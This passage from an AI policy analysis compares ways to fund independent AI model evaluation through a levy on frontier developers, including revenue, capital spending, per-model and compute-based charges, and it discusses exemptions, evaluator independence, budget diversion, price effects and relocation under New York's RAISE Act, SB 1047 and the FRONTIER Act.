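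Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of AI auditing. $100 million would employ about 330 specialists for a year at $300,000 each, which may be roughly as many as now work in the field. But there aren't another 330 experienced specialists available to hire, so a fund that spent all the money in its first year might mostly bid up the salaries of the existing ones. It would do better to start smaller and spend a large share on training new specialists.

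### Five ways to divide $100 million

Suppose five developers must pay $100 million a year between them. Together they have $200 billion in revenue, spend $200 billion on AI data centres and chips, and release 20 new models. Renting the computing power used to train those models would cost $50 billion.

Two of the five developers each have $65 billion in revenue and release five models, trained with $15 billion worth of computing. One spends $100 billion on its own data centres, while the other rents nearly all its computing power and has only $2 billion in capital spending. A third developer, the entrant, has $500 million in revenue, rents all its computing power, and releases one model trained with $500 million worth of computing.

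| Basis of the charge | Large developer that builds data centres | Large developer that rents | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.05% of revenue | $32.5 million | $32.5 million | $250,000 |
| 0.05% of capital spending | $50 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| $5 million per new model | $25 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| 0.2% of the value of training compute | $30 million | $30 million | $1 million |

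Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, but $20 million is about 0.03% of a large developer's revenue and 4% of the entrant's.

A charge on capital spending, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would make the developer that builds data centres pay 50 times as much as the one that rents, even though their models need similar testing. If the rented data centres belonged to a cloud company that didn't develop frontier models, nobody would pay the charge on them. If they belonged to another frontier developer, that developer would pay the charge on its competitor's computing as well as its own, and might add the cost to the rent.

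The FRONTIER Act contains a better definition, but uses it only to decide which developers the law covers. The bill counts all amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, whether the company treats them as immediate costs or as long-term investments, so rent for computing power counts. It also adds up three years of spending, which would keep a developer's levy from jumping in the year it built a data centre. But the definition includes money spent on evaluation, so a levy on this basis would slightly penalise testing. At 0.05%, a $10 million test would add only $5,000 to the levy, and lawmakers could easily exclude evaluation spending.

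Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but most of it may have nothing to do with AI. Under the RAISE Act, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a company is a large developer. If New York also used that figure to set the shares, a group with $400 billion in revenue, mostly from advertising, would pay about six times as much as a specialist AI developer with $65 billion. If only AI revenue counted, the group would have to estimate how much of its revenue from search advertising or office software came from AI, and it would have a reason to estimate low.

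A charge per model follows the evaluators' workload more closely, but the government has to define what counts as a new model. SB 1047 generally treated a modified copy as a derivative of the original, rather than a new model, unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power that trained the original. Under that rule, a developer could avoid a $5 million charge by stopping at 24%. The workload bands that Kalkar and colleagues propose would reduce this problem by charging something for smaller changes too.

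SB 1047 also valued computing power at average market prices for cloud computing, both to decide which models it covered and to limit fines, so a model would not have counted as cheaper because its developer owned the chips. A levy that used the same prices would treat the two large developers equally. However, it would charge very little for a dangerous model that was cheap to train, and it would miss the computing that a model uses after training.

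No single basis for a levy measures both what a developer can afford and how much testing its models need. A combination would probably work best. Total spending on AI development could determine most of a developer's bill, and a smaller charge for each evaluation could cover some of the work it creates. The NRC similarly divides its costs between annual fees and hourly charges.

### Entrants and open-weight developers

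A revenue threshold can exempt entrants, but those that grow past it face a sudden charge. If the five developers paid equal shares and the threshold were $500 million, a developer would owe nothing just below the threshold and $20 million just above it. A government can avoid this jump by charging only for revenue above the threshold. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer with $600 million in revenue would owe $50,000.

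A revenue threshold also exempts developers funded by investors rather than sales. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on training and sold almost nothing would owe New York nothing, even if its model needed months of testing. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt it, because the Act's thresholds require revenue as well as spending. A threshold based on spending alone would include it.

Open-weight developers publish the files that make up a model so that anyone can run or modify it. One argument for charging them less is that they often earn little from a widely used model, and some of its users are researchers who study its safety. But testing before release matters even more for these models, because a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. A government could exempt a small open-weight developer from the levy but still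 require the test, and other developers would cover the cost.

Such an exemption should depend on what the developer can afford, since open-weight developers include companies as large as Meta. The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, but has no general exemption for open-weight models. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a committee to advise on incentives, including tax credits, for open-source models below its thresholds.

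### Whether the payers would control the testers

When five companies provide all of a fund's money, its managers may hesitate to upset any of them, especially one that pays a large share. Under the charge on capital spending, the developer that builds its own data centres would provide half of the $100 million.

A compulsory levy gives that developer less power than a voluntary fund would, because the developer can't legally stop paying when it dislikes a report. Kalkar and colleagues also propose keeping companies and IVOs out of the fund's governance and holding a reserve in case income falls. These rules would make the evaluators much more independent than they are when a developer hires them directly. But the five companies could still ask lawmakers to cut the fees, and a change of government can quickly reduce a levy-funded budget, as the PCAOB's recent history shows.

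### Whether the money would reach the testers

Developers could also complain that officials would spend the money on something else. SB 1047 would have put the fees into a special fund for the division's work, but the division could have spent them only with the legislature's approval. In a bad budget year, lawmakers could have left the money in the fund while developers kept paying.

The worry in New York is that developers could have to pay for things that have little to do with AI. The department can charge them for indirect costs, which might include part of its rent and computer systems.

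A law can limit what the money pays for, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest a yearly independent audit with published results. The legislature could also require officials to subtract any surplus from the next year's bills. These rules would make diversion harder to hide, but they would do less to stop a legislature from withholding the money. The law could let the fund spend its income without yearly approval, although elected lawmakers would then have less control over its budget.

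### Higher prices and barriers to entry

Developers could pass a levy on to their customers, but a broad levy would raise prices very little. If developers passed on all of a 0.05% charge on revenue, a $20 monthly subscription would cost one cent more.

Equal shares would affect competition more than prices. To recover its $20 million, the entrant would need to add 80 cents to a $20 subscription, while its large rivals would need to add less than a cent. The entrant would probably have to keep its price close to theirs and bear most of the cost itself. Some entrants would give up, which gives large developers a reason to support equal shares. Large developers would also pay less under equal shares than under any other charge in the table, except for the one that rents, which would pay less under a charge on capital spending. A charge based on revenue would remove most of the barrier to entrants.

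A $250,000 levy could help entrants if it paid for the tests the law required, since the test in the earlier example costs $10 million. If entrants still had to hire their own evaluators, the levy would only add to their costs.

### Whether developers would move away

A developer can't escape New York's charge by moving its headquarters to New Jersey. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so the developer would also have to stop offering its models to New Yorkers. A developer that earned 3% of its $65 billion in revenue in New York would give up almost $2 billion in sales to avoid a bill of perhaps $1 million or $2 million. The entrant would earn $15 million there, so a $1 million bill under equal shares might make it consider leaving, but a $12,500 bill would not.

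The threat to build data centres abroad is not much stronger. At 0.05%, the charge on a $10 billion data centre would be $5 million. Differences in electricity prices, taxes and construction times could easily matter more. A government could also base the levy on a company's worldwide spending and collect it from every large developer that sold to its residents, so moving the data centre would not change the bill. The levy would still miss foreign developers with no customers in the country, and the government would find foreign accounts harder to check.

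Developers have a stronger objection to paying many states at once. If ten states each set up an office like New York's and charged a developer $1 million a year, the developer would pay $10 million a year for ten offices to review much the same reports. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which would probably have suspended New York's charge. A national levy could avoid the duplication and pay for testing, but the FRONTIER Act's registration fee would only avoid the duplication.
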